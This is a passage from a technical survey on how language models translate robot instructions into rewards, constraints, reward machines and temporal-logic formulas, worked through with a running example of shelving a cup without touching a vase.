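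### NARRATE: a looser template with constraints

Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, gave GPT-4 access to hard constraints. One call splits the instruction into subtasks. For each subtask, another call writes the objective c and the constraints g and h as mathematical expressions, and the planner minimises c subject to g ≤ 0 and h = 0. Only this outer structure is fixed. For the vase, GPT-4 could write

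g = d − ‖x_gripper − x_vase‖ ≤ 0,

where d is the smallest permitted distance. "Then" also has a place, in the order of the subtasks. But the system moves on when the cost is low enough, when it stops changing, or when time runs out, so the robot could start carrying before it has grasped the cup.

On three cube-arranging tasks, with 50 simulated runs each, constraints raised the average success rate from 35% to 75% and cut the share of runs that failed through a collision from 57% to 5%. In a task with two arms carrying a frying pan, GPT-4 wrote a constraint requiring the distance between the grippers to stay constant so that they wouldn't drop the pan. The system succeeded in 30% of runs with constraints and in none without them. Ismail and colleagues did not test a version with carefully tuned penalties, so their results show that the planner needs information about obstacles, but not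 how much of the benefit comes from making the constraints hard.

The constraints can also be wrong. In the paper's example, the gripper has to stay at least half a side length from the centre of each cube it should avoid. The corners of a cube are 0.87 side lengths from its centre, so the gripper can cut through a corner without violating the formula. The formula also leaves out the gripper's width. Similarly, the vase formula above covers the gripper but not the robot's elbow. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies the constraints GPT-4 writes, so they cannot guarantee safe execution.

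*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *NARRATE*, went back to a fixed formula. The researchers object that *NARRATE* needed expert-written examples and that small changes to its prompt could greatly change the success rate. In their system, a language model still splits the instruction into subtasks, but a small neural network, trained on demonstrations of 90 subtasks, chooses the formula's weights for each one. Success on wiping a pan rose from 62% to 94%, and results on the cube tasks stayed within four percentage points of *NARRATE*'s.

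*DEMONSTRATE* also compares every new subtask with the demonstrated ones and rejects the task if it can't find a plan made of sufficiently similar steps. The demonstrations covered movements of 4 to 12 centimetres. The robot opened a drawer by 5.8 centimetres when asked for 5 and by 8.9 when asked for 10, and it rejected a request for 15. Rejecting a task is safer than guessing, but a user with an unusual request would first have to supply more demonstrations.

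### Learning from users' corrections

*Language to Rewards* does not retain a user's corrections after the conversation ends. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) used such conversations as training data. They asked 35 people without technical expertise to teach simulated robots by chat, across 78 tasks and five types of robot. The users saw the robot move but gave no feedback on the code.

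The team then fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on successful conversations to predict how each would continue, including what the user would say next. When a new user writes, the model generates eight possible continuations. The system picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns and sends its first piece of code to the robot. The method is named for this step, which applies the idea of MPC to the conversation, while ordinary MPC still controls the robot's movements.

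The success rate rose from 39.4% to 66.3% on 27 tasks that the team kept out of training. Successful conversations took an average of 1.9 user messages, down from 2.4. A second round of fine-tuning on new conversations did not improve results further. Users judged whether the robot had succeeded, so any mistake they overlooked counted as a success and could enter the training data.

Liang and colleagues also removed one of the original limits by letting the model put several rewards in sequence, separated by conditions such as "wait until the apple is at least 25 centimetres high". For the cup, the model could activate the first row of the table, wait until the gripper holds the cup, and then switch to the second row, keeping the vase term active throughout.

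### Templates in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to restrict what the model may change, particularly for cars. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), the model adjusts the weights and constraint limits of an MPC controller within set ranges, and the prompt forbids it to create new ones. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) allows only whole-number weights from 0 to 10. The model must also explain each change in simple terms without mentioning weights or costs. A passenger who reads only the explanation would not notice if it didn't match the weights.

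*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed library of 12 residuals but lets OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol arrange them in stages. Each stage has costs that guide the motion and thresholds that determine when it ends. The model reviews its program and revises it after failed attempts in simulation. On four tabletop tasks with ten trials each, 65% of the first programs succeeded, and 90% did after at most two revisions. Without the library, only 35% of the first programs succeeded, so the library still helped a 2026 model.

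In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's final stage still included the cost term for holding the object, so the robot did not release the eraser it was supposed to put down. The first row of the cup table would cause the same problem. The vase would be somewhat safer, even if nobody had mentioned it, because in every stage the controller adds a penalty for moving objects that the program doesn't list as movable. The penalty is soft, though, and doesn't apply to a touch that leaves the vase in place.

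Lu and colleagues also ran *Language to Rewards* with GPT-5.6 Sol on their four tasks, and it succeeded in only 27.5% of trials. These tasks differ from the 2023 ones, but an experiment by Cicek and colleagues suggests a reason for the low score. Using *Language to Rewards*, their robot picked up a box in all ten trials, but failed in all ten when it had to push a cutting board into position before picking the board up. A human expert limited to a single cost function for the whole board task also failed ten times. When the expert could build a finite-state machine with a separate cost for each phase, the robot succeeded in eight of ten trials.

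## How does a reward machine represent an instruction with several steps?

The human expert in Cicek and colleagues' cutting-board experiment needed a finite-state machine to divide the task into phases. A reward machine includes this division in the form into which the language model translates the goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, arguing that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well have access to its structure.

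### The parts of the machine

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a reward machine by these parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states. It includes an initial state u₀, an accepting state u_A for success and a rejecting state u_R for failure that the agent cannot undo.
- P, the set of propositions.
- δᵤ(u, σ), the transition function. It gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of propositions that are currently true.
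- δᵣ(u, u′), the reward for moving from u to u′.

The cup instruction needs four machine states: Start (the initial state), Grasped, Done (accepting) and Failed (rejecting).

| From | Condition | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *vase* | Failed | 0 |
| Start | *held* and not *vase* | Grasped | 0 |
| Grasped | *vase* | Failed | 0 |
| Grasped | *shelved* and not *vase* | Done | 1 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The conditions for leaving a state must be mutually exclusive. Without "not *vase*" in the second row, a step at which the robot grasps the cup and touches the vase would have two possible outcomes.

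The table contains no weight for the vase. The direct route from the earlier example, which brushes the vase, now has a return of 0, and the detour still has 0.13, so the robot should take the detour. An engineer who also wants the robot to prefer standing still to touching the vase can put a reward of −1 on the two transitions to Failed.

In the more general version by Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of a single number. The Start state could then reward the gripper for approaching the cup, and the Grasped state could reward it for bringing the cup closer to the shelf. An engineer could therefore use reward code or template terms within each state.

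### Three episodes, step by step

In a successful episode, the labelling function might produce the labels { }, {*held*}, {*held*}, {*shelved*}. The machine begins in Start and stays there after the first label. It moves to Grasped after the second, stays there after the third, and moves to Done after the fourth. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

Suppose instead that the labels are { }, {*held*}, {*held*, *vase*}. The machine reaches Grasped as before and then moves to Failed. The episode ends with a total reward of 0, so the robot can't make up for contact with the vase by shelving the cup afterwards.

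If the arm pushes the cup onto the shelf with its elbow, the labels are { }, {*shelved*}, {*shelved*}, and the machine stays in Start. Parac and colleagues call such a sequence an incomplete trace, as opposed to a goal trace or a dead-end trace.

The table also specifies details that the instruction left open, though an engineer may want to change them. As written, the robot may put the cup down on the way, or even grasp it once, drop it and then shove it onto the shelf. If the cup starts on the shelf, the robot has to lift it and put it back. The ban on touching the vase ends when the cup arrives, so the arm may hit the vase as it swings back. To extend the ban to the swing, the engineer would add a state between Grasped and Done, and a fourth proposition for "the arm is back in its resting position".

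To forbid putting the cup down, the engineer would add a transition from Grasped to Failed for when neither *held* nor *shelved* is true. But when the gripper opens just above the shelf, the cup may fall for one step before it comes to rest. Neither proposition is true at that step, so the machine would count a successful delivery as a failure. Adding a state in which the machine waits one step for *shelved* would fix this.

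### Why the reward becomes Markovian

Suppose the cup stands on the table with the open gripper beside it. In one run, the robot has not grasped the cup yet. In another, it has grasped the cup and put it down to change its grip. In both runs, the arm then pushes the cup onto the shelf. The environment state, the action and the next environment state are the same, but the reward machine gives a reward of 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. The reward therefore depends on history, as in the earlier example of the brushed vase.

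The solution is to treat the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state as the state of a larger decision process, which computer scientists call the *product* of the two. With L as the labelling function, its transition probabilities are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the machine state updates deterministically from the label. The reward is δᵣ(u, u′). In the example, the two runs reach different pairs, (s, Start) and (s, Grasped), so the reward depends only on the latest transition between pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task with the machine attached.

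The policy then has the form π(a | s, u), so it must receive the machine state u as an input. The machine state serves as memory, as `was_held` did in the reward code. An engineer had to think of that variable, whereas the product supplies the memory for any reward machine. This makes the learning problem larger, because the agent may have to learn different behaviour for each machine state. For the cup, the increase is small because the robot still has something to do in only two states.

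The learner also learns faster when it can see the machine's structure. After each real step, it can work out what the machine would have done in each of its other states and learn from those imagined steps too. If the arm touches the vase before grasping the cup, the learner also finds out that the same movement would have led from Grasped to Failed. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, still reaches an optimal policy when it learns from these imagined steps.

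The machine can also supply a potential for reward shaping. *RM-VLM* computes this potential from the machine alone, without considering the environment, by discounting the final reward by 0.9 for each machine transition needed to reach it. Grasped gets the value 0.9, Start gets 0.81, and both end states get 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 ≈ 0.08 for a grasp and −0.9 for touching the vase after the grasp. The learner gets early feedback on both events, and the best policy stays the same.

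### LARL-RM: a language model as adviser

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language model a modest role. In their system, LARL-RM, the environment already pays the right reward according to a hidden reward machine, and the agent has to work out that machine from experience. GPT-3.5-Turbo narrows the search:

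1. The prompt asks GPT to act as an expert, for instance on American traffic rules, and to explain step by step how to turn right at an intersection.
2. Further prompts ask it to match these steps to given propositions, such as "the light is green", and to lay out states and transitions.
3. The result is an automaton without rewards. It sorts sequences of labels into those that might earn a reward and those that cannot.
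4. A logic solver looks for the smallest reward machine that fits the automaton and the episodes that contradicted earlier guesses. The agent trains with this machine.
5. If an episode earns a reward although the automaton had ruled it out, the system adds the episode to the prompt and asks for a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, it carries on without advice.

If episodes are long enough, the agent almost surely reaches an optimal policy, however bad the advice is. In two simulated driving tasks, with five runs each, LARL-RM converged about 30% faster than learning without advice. In the second task, GPT's automaton required a route through a particular intersection. GPT dropped this requirement after the agent earned a reward by another route.

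Only an automaton that is too strict can trigger such a correction. If GPT left out the vase, its automaton would not rule out any rewarded episode, so the prompt would never change. The agent would have to learn about the vase from episodes in which the hidden machine unexpectedly gave no reward, which is possible only if somebody has already formalised the cup instruction.

### ARM-FM: a machine, code and a sentence for each state

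In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the entire specification. One instance, the generator, proposes a machine in a fixed text format. Another, the critic, checks it for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. They repeat this for several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any of them. GPT-4o also writes a Python function for each proposition and a sentence for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key".

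The policy receives this sentence as a vector of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, so an agent that has learned to pick up a red key can apply some of that learning to picking up a blue one. In one demonstration, an agent solved a new combination of familiar subtasks without further training.

For a task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square, GPT-4o's reward machine gives 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 1 for the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent loses the key, so picking it up and dropping it gains nothing. The agent receives these rewards on top of the environment's own reward for finishing.

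The team averaged its training results over only three random seeds, but some of the differences were large:

- On three long tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys and doors, the agent earned nearly the full reward. The same learner without the machine made no progress, and neither did a version with a bonus for curiosity or a language model that chose the actions itself.
- In a Minecraft-like 3D world, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. With the machine it consistently completed the sequence, and without it the agent hardly got started.
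- On most of the robot-arm tasks from the benchmark Meta-World, the machine raised the success rate above that of an agent rewarded only at the end. One of these tasks, placing a puck on a shelf, closely resembles the cup task without the vase. It needed more careful tuning of the learning algorithm before the agent succeeded reliably.

The team also had open models of various sizes write machines, labelling code and sentences for 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a generator of grid-world puzzles. Larger models' outputs were rated correct more often. The rater was a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the models that scored well. Agents trained on at most ten of these tasks at once, so for nearly all of the 1,000 machines, the only evidence of correctness is that model's rating.

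People had to help in some environments. In one MiniGrid task, GPT-4o's reward machine didn't account for the possibility that the agent might drop the key. In another, its machine gave too few intermediate rewards. For Meta-World, a person rescaled the rewards because the agent grasped objects and then didn't move them. The published version still gives 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, but subtracts only 0.4 when the agent lets go and returns to the start, so each loop yields a net reward of 0.2.

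The published diamond machine also contains an error. It assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions from the first state, but those transitions don't exist. As written, the machine would reward the agent only for wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the team presumably trained it with a different version. The whole machine fits on about twenty lines, so a reader can find such a mistake.

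### Who decides whether the cup is held?

A reward machine depends on accurate labels. In ARM-FM, the labelling functions read the simulator's internal variables. To check whether the agent has a key, the code looks up which object the simulator lists as carried. This lookup is exact and takes little compute, but a real kitchen has no such list. Even in a simulator, the code may test the wrong condition. GPT-4o's function for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent stands in the five leftmost columns of the grid, which is correct only if the goal room is there.

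LARL-RM takes both propositions and labels as given. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns the labelling function from recorded runs, but people have to label those runs first.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) removed the separate labelling function by using conditions that refer directly to the numbers the agent observes. Their machines matched the results of ordinary reward machines. For the cup, a condition might be "the cup is more than five centimetres above the table and less than two centimetres from the gripper". An engineer can write this if the robot observes positions. If it observes camera pixels, there is no obvious number to use in the condition.

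### RM-VLM: labels from images

*RM-VLM* (November 2026) uses Gemma 4, an open model from Google, both to write the reward machine and to judge the images. Gemma first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and lists the propositions they need. It then writes a small machine for each part of a task that the agent can complete independently, and a program combines these machines.

The system labels recorded episodes by querying Gemma about one proposition at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?", with one example image where the answer is yes and one where it is no. A small neural network then learns to reproduce Gemma's answers, because querying Gemma at every step would be too slow.

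Of the 120 machines generated for 12 tasks, 114 accepted the same label sequences, up to a length of 15, as a machine written by an expert. The other six were malformed, for example because two conditions could hold at once. When Gemma was given the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were right. Splitting the task helped a lot. When Gemma had to write one large machine instead, it failed in all 30 attempts on three robot-arm tasks whose steps can be done in several orders.

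For training, however, the researchers used the expert's machines and propositions, so the success rates measure how well an agent learns from Gemma's labels and don't reflect the effect of the occasional malformed machine.

### One belief update

If Gemma mistakenly reports *vase* even once, the cup machine moves to Failed and stays there. If this happened at 2% of steps, independently of each other, a clean detour of 200 steps would have a chance of only 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, of ending without a false alarm.

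For this reason, the system keeps a *belief*, a probability for each machine state. When a reported label σ̃ arrives, the weight for moving from u to u′ is

C(u, u′, σ̃) = Σ_σ P(σ | u) · [δᵤ(u, σ) = u′] · P(σ̃ | σ).

The sum runs over every label σ that might be true. P(σ | u) is the probability of that label in machine state u, before anyone looks at the image. The square bracket is 1 if the label would take the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. P(σ̃ | σ) is the probability that Gemma outputs σ̃ if σ is true. The system multiplies each weight by the old belief in u, adds up the results for each u′, and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

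The paper's example is a grid of 64 cells, six of which contain an object. Each object is red, green or blue, and either a circle or a triangle. The task is to reach a red object. Gemma reports a proposition with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. It now reports "red" but no shape.

| What may be true | Probability beforehand | Probability of this report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
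| The cell is empty | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.0407 | 0.0369 |
| Green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² = 0.0005 | 0.00003 |
| Red object | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.0772 | 0.0024 |

Only the last row leads to the accepting state, so the belief in success is 0.0024 divided by the total of 0.0393, or 6%, and the belief in the initial state is 94%. If Gemma had reported "red" and "circle", the belief in success would have been 84%, because every red object also has a shape and a second false report is unlikely.

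The agent's reward is the change in the estimated reward it has earned so far. If success gives a reward of 1, the doubtful report gives 0.06 and the convincing one gives 0.84.

The same calculation would keep isolated false alarms from misleading the cup robot. If the arm touches the vase at one step in 1,000, and Gemma detects contact with probability 0.9 and reports it falsely with probability 0.02, a single report of *vase* raises the belief in Failed to only about 4%.

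Errors in successive images are rarely independent, though. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a mining robot that gives a cell a 60% chance of containing gold when it really contains worthless pyrite. If the robot treats each dig in that cell as an independent chance, its belief that it has found gold rises from 0.6 to 0.84 after two digs and 0.94 after three. The update in *RM-VLM* also assumes independent errors. If the camera angle made the arm look as if it were touching the vase when it wasn't, 16 images in a row would be enough, with the numbers above, to make Failed the more likely state. Li and colleagues propose a model that predicts the machine state from the whole history instead of combining separate labels.

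### What labelling errors cost

The researchers tested the system in a simple grid world, a 3D room seen from the agent's point of view, and a simulation of a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube. They compared it with three methods that use no reward machine: imitating the recorded behaviour, asking Gemma how far the whole task has progressed, and asking Gemma whether the whole task is complete. The system did better than all three on each of the 12 tasks. The table gives success rates for five of the tasks, averaged over five seeds.

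| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit three colours in order, avoid triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arm: put the cube into the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Arm: close and lock the drawer and window | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Room: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

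The last task, like the cup instruction, is a sequence with a prohibition. True labels would hardly have helped there, so most of the failures must have another cause, such as the learning algorithm or the agent's limited view.

Labels matter most for the drawer and window. Gemma correctly judged whether the cube was in the drawer in 99% of images, but it correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59%. The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. Even so, a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on the closing and locking task with the same labels, though it did worse than the original algorithm on the two tasks with the cube.

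Keeping a belief made a clear difference when labels were poor. On the task of opening both the drawer and the window, the success rate was 0.98 with the full belief and 0.59 when the system treated every label as correct. Part of the gain came from physical facts that people had written into the prompt, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. The machine then has a separate state for the unlocked drawer, and a false "open" label cannot make it skip that state.

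The researchers also flipped true labels at random in the second grid task of the table. With 2% of labels flipped, the success rate was 0.85 with the belief and 0.70 without it. With 5% flipped, the rates were 0.79 and 0.42.

Using the belief still requires human labels, because somebody has to measure how often Gemma is wrong about each proposition. The researchers estimated these rates by comparing its answers with true labels on some recorded runs. On another grid task with 5% of labels flipped, assuming half the true error rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced the success rate from 0.52 to zero.

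Labelling also takes a lot of computing time. Gemma needed about 70 GPU-hours for the robot-arm recordings and 125 for the 3D room, while training one policy took about 4 and 8.5 GPU-hours respectively. The labels can be reused for every task in the same environment, so the labelling time per task falls as the number of tasks grows. To save time on the robot arm, Gemma labelled only every tenth image, and the system filled in the labels between them. That works for a drawer, which stays open for a while. But if the cup robot touched the vase for three steps, there would be a 70% chance that none of the images Gemma labelled showed the contact.

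## How does a sentence become a temporal-logic formula, and the formula a reward?

A language model writing a reward machine has to specify every state and transition, whereas in temporal logic it writes one formula about the whole run and a program derives the states. The formula contains no reward, so a second step has to add one, and this step can change which policy is best.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

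Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer systems. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of labels. In the table, a and b stand for propositions or for smaller formulas.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| ¬a | a is false now |
| a ∧ b | a and b are both true now |
| a ∨ b | at least one of a and b is true now |
| a → b | if a is true now, b is true now |
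| X a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G a | a is true now and at every later step ("always") |
| a U b | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that ("until") |

The cup instruction becomes

F(*held* ∧ F *shelved*) ∧ G ¬*vase*.

The formula is true if the gripper holds the cup at some step, the cup rests on the shelf at that step or later, and the robot never touches the vase. The labels { }, {*held*}, {*held*}, {*shelved*}, followed by {*shelved*} forever, satisfy it. If the arm pushes the cup onto the shelf with its elbow, *held* never becomes true, so the formula is false. This pattern is common, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* uses it for "Visit street 5, then house 4, and never enter parking lot 2".

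Small changes to the formula settle the questions that the instruction left open.

| Formula | Effect |
|---|---|
| F *held* ∧ F *shelved* ∧ G ¬*vase* | The order no longer matters. The arm may push the cup onto the shelf and grip it there afterwards. |
| F(*held* ∧ ¬*shelved* ∧ F *shelved*) ∧ G ¬*vase* | If the cup starts on the shelf, the robot has to take it off and put it back. |
| F(*held* ∧ F G *shelved*) ∧ G ¬*vase* | From some step on, the cup has to stay on the shelf for good. |
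| F *held* ∧ G(*held* → (*held* U *shelved*)) ∧ G ¬*vase* | The robot may not put the cup down anywhere else on the way. |
| ¬*vase* U (*held* ∧ (¬*vase* U *shelved*)) | The ban on touching the vase ends when the cup arrives. |

Such a formula is easy to get slightly wrong. F(*held* ∧ (*held* U *shelved*)) does not forbid putting the cup down, although it seems to mean "pick it up and hold it until it is on the shelf". If the robot grasps the cup, sets it on the table, grasps it again and carries it to the shelf, the formula is still true, because F requires only one step from which the rest holds, and the second grasp provides it.

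The last formula in the table is almost equivalent to the reward machine for the cup. They differ only at the step when *shelved* becomes true, because "until" puts no condition on that step. If the robot touches the vase at that step, it satisfies the formula, but the reward machine moves to Failed.

### From a sentence to a formula

Translators usually separate the names in a sentence from its logical structure. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, describe a system for navigation commands called Lang2LTL. It handles "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank" like this:

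1. GPT-4 finds the phrases that name places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system turns each phrase and each entry of a map database into a vector and picks the closest entries, here *walmart* and *chase*. It replaces the phrases with the placeholders A and B.
3. A fine-tuned version of T5, a small language model from Google, translates the skeleton "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
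4. A program puts the names back, which gives F *walmart* ∧ (¬*walmart* U *chase*).

The model in step 3 receives no street names, so it can learn from commands about any city and then work in a new one. Steps 1 and 2 were each right about 98% of the time. In 21 cities outside the training data, the whole system translated 82% of commands correctly. It did worse on types of formula that were missing from its training data. The match in step 2 can also be arbitrary. For example, if the map contains two branches of Starbucks, the system picks one at random.

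Lang2LTL would struggle with the cup instruction because it doesn't resolve pronouns, such as the "it" in "put it on the shelf", and because *held* and *shelved* are conditions rather than places. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) uses a placeholder for each whole condition. The cup skeleton would then be "prop_1, then prop_2, and never prop_3", which would translate to F(prop_1 ∧ F prop_2) ∧ G ¬prop_3.

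Chen and colleagues needed many pairs of sentences and formulas to train their translator, a fine-tuned T5. A program generated random formulas, GPT-3 described them in English, and people corrected the descriptions, which took about 150 hours for 15,000 pairs. The translator was right on 97.5% of test sentences produced this way, but on only 90.1% of sentences that volunteers wrote themselves. Accuracy also depended heavily on notation. The 97.5% was for formulas with operators written as words between their arguments, as in "prop_1 until prop_2". When the operator came first, accuracy fell to 73.1%, although the formulas meant the same.

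### How accurate is the translation?

Small models can be nearly perfect on skeletons if the sentences resemble their training data. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) presents GraFT, a system that restricts what T5 can write. After each symbol, a program rules out every next symbol that the grammar of temporal logic doesn't allow. This leaves between 1 and 20 options out of about 32,000, and the result is always a well-formed formula.

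With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated 99.1% to 99.9% of sentences correctly on three older datasets, but the dataset with the highest score contains only 39 different formulas. When the researchers trained GraFT on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy ranged from 21% to 63%. Unfamiliar sentences can't fully explain the low accuracy, because in that experiment GraFT scored only 48% to 73% even on the datasets it had trained on. A grammar also can't rule out a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. F ¬*vase* is as well-formed as G ¬*vase*, but it only requires one moment at which the robot isn't touching the vase.

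The benchmark by English and colleagues shows how far accuracy drops in three scenarios when the translator also has to match phrases to the environment's labels:

| | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton translated correctly (NL2TL) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All phrases in a sentence matched to the right labels (best model) | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Final formula counted as correct (NL2TL with the best matching) | 54% | 60% | 46% |

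The warehouse has 80 kinds of object, and the sentences paraphrase their names, for example "long chair" for a bench. The warehouse's 46% in the last row is hard to reconcile with the 13% above it. The figures in the last row almost exactly match the results of a test that a formula passes if it accepts one good run and rejects one bad run. A formula with a wrong label can pass that test, so the share of fully correct formulas is probably lower than 46%. The models that did the matching ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

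*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (November 2026) tested two such models, using a program to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to the intended one.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas with shapes absent from training | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
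| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The local translator is a classifier with about 400 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions. For familiar patterns, it answers all the questions at once, such as whether the robot has to avoid a place and which one. This takes about 0.06 seconds on a laptop and about one second on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. For nested formulas, it chooses symbols from the outside in. In the cup example, it would first choose the ∧ that joins the two halves of the formula, then F and G, then the inner ∧ and ¬, then *held*, the second F and *vase*, and finally *shelved*.

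The rover commands combine eleven known patterns, and the cup formula combines two patterns of that kind, an ordered visit and a prohibition. A current model would therefore probably write the cup formula correctly if given the three propositions. All translators in this comparison received a list of candidate propositions, so the results measure how well they build the formula but not how well they would match "long chair" to *bench*.

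### From the formula to an automaton

A program can convert any LTL formula into an automaton that reads the labels one by one. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses automata in which some states are accepting. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The automaton for the cup formula closely resembles the reward machine, with the states Start, Grasped and Failed. But the task continues after the automaton reaches its accepting state, Delivered, because G ¬*vase* applies to all later steps. Touching the vase after delivery still leads to Failed, so a successful run reaches Delivered and stays there forever.

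Some formulas require the agent to commit to a prediction. F G *shelved* is true if the cup eventually stays on the shelf forever, which no finite number of steps can confirm. The automaton therefore has an extra action, a jump, which the agent can take when it expects the cup to stay there. If *shelved* is false at any step after the jump, the automaton reaches a dead end.

The agent usually gets a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting state and 0 for every other step. As with a reward machine, it learns on pairs of environment state and automaton state, and it can also learn from imagined steps. These imagined steps sped up learning in Voloshin and colleagues' experiments.

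The formula doesn't determine this reward, though. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) defines the best policy as the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Its environments return a reward of zero by default, and each learning method has to add its own. Some of the methods it compares train a policy to pursue one subgoal at a time, such as "make *held* true and keep *vase* false". The agent can then attempt new formulas without retraining.

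### Why discounting can favour the riskier policy

Suppose the direct route to the shelf takes 50 steps and touches the vase in 30% of runs, while the detour takes 200 steps and never touches it. The detour satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the direct route with probability 0.7, so the detour is better.

Now the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in Delivered, with a discount factor of 0.99. A run that arrives after 50 steps has a discounted return of 0.99⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.99), or about 60, and a run that arrives after 200 steps has a return of about 13. On average, the return is 0.7 × 60 = 42 on the direct route and 13 on the detour, so the agent learns to take the direct route. It would do so even if it hit the vase in 77% of runs on that route.

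A discount factor closer to 1 helps in this case. At 0.9999, the agent prefers the direct route only if it touches the vase in fewer than about 1.5% of runs. But Voloshin and colleagues give an example in which raising the discount factor makes matters worse. An agent chooses once between two actions:

- The safe action always leads to a loop that passes through an accepting state at every second step. Its value is 1 / (1 − γ²).
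- The risky action leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent occupies at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Its value is α / (1 − γ).

The risky action has the higher value whenever α > 1 / (1 + γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, the safe action has a value of 50 and the risky one 60, even though the safe action always satisfies the formula and the risky one fails 40% of the time. As γ approaches 1, the threshold for α falls to one half. The agent earns more reward by visiting accepting states more often, but the formula only requires that the visits never stop.

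Voloshin and colleagues' solution, *eventual discounting*, applies the discount factor only after a step in an accepting state, so time spent in other states does not reduce the return. With γ = 0.99, every run that satisfies the formula is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, however long it takes to reach its first accepting state. The detour is worth 100 and the direct route 70. In the second example, the safe action is worth 100 and the risky one 60.

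Failed runs can still earn something. If the robot shelves the cup and brushes the vase ten steps later on its way back, it keeps nearly 10 points for a run that violates the formula. Voloshin and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. The learned objective's best policy falls short of the highest possible probability of satisfaction by at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest average number of accepting steps that any policy collects in its failed runs. If O is 5 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 0.10. If some policy can keep the cup on the shelf for a thousand steps before it hits the vase, the bound is useless at this γ. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) describes eventual discounting as a common approach and adds that it is approximately optimal when the discount factor is properly chosen. In an unknown environment, nobody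 knows O in advance, so it's hard to tell which discount factor is close enough to 1.

### What an agent can learn from finite data

Even a perfect reward would not remove the difficulty of guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of steps. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when a learner can give this guarantee. For any tolerated error ε and probability of failure δ, the learner must produce a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

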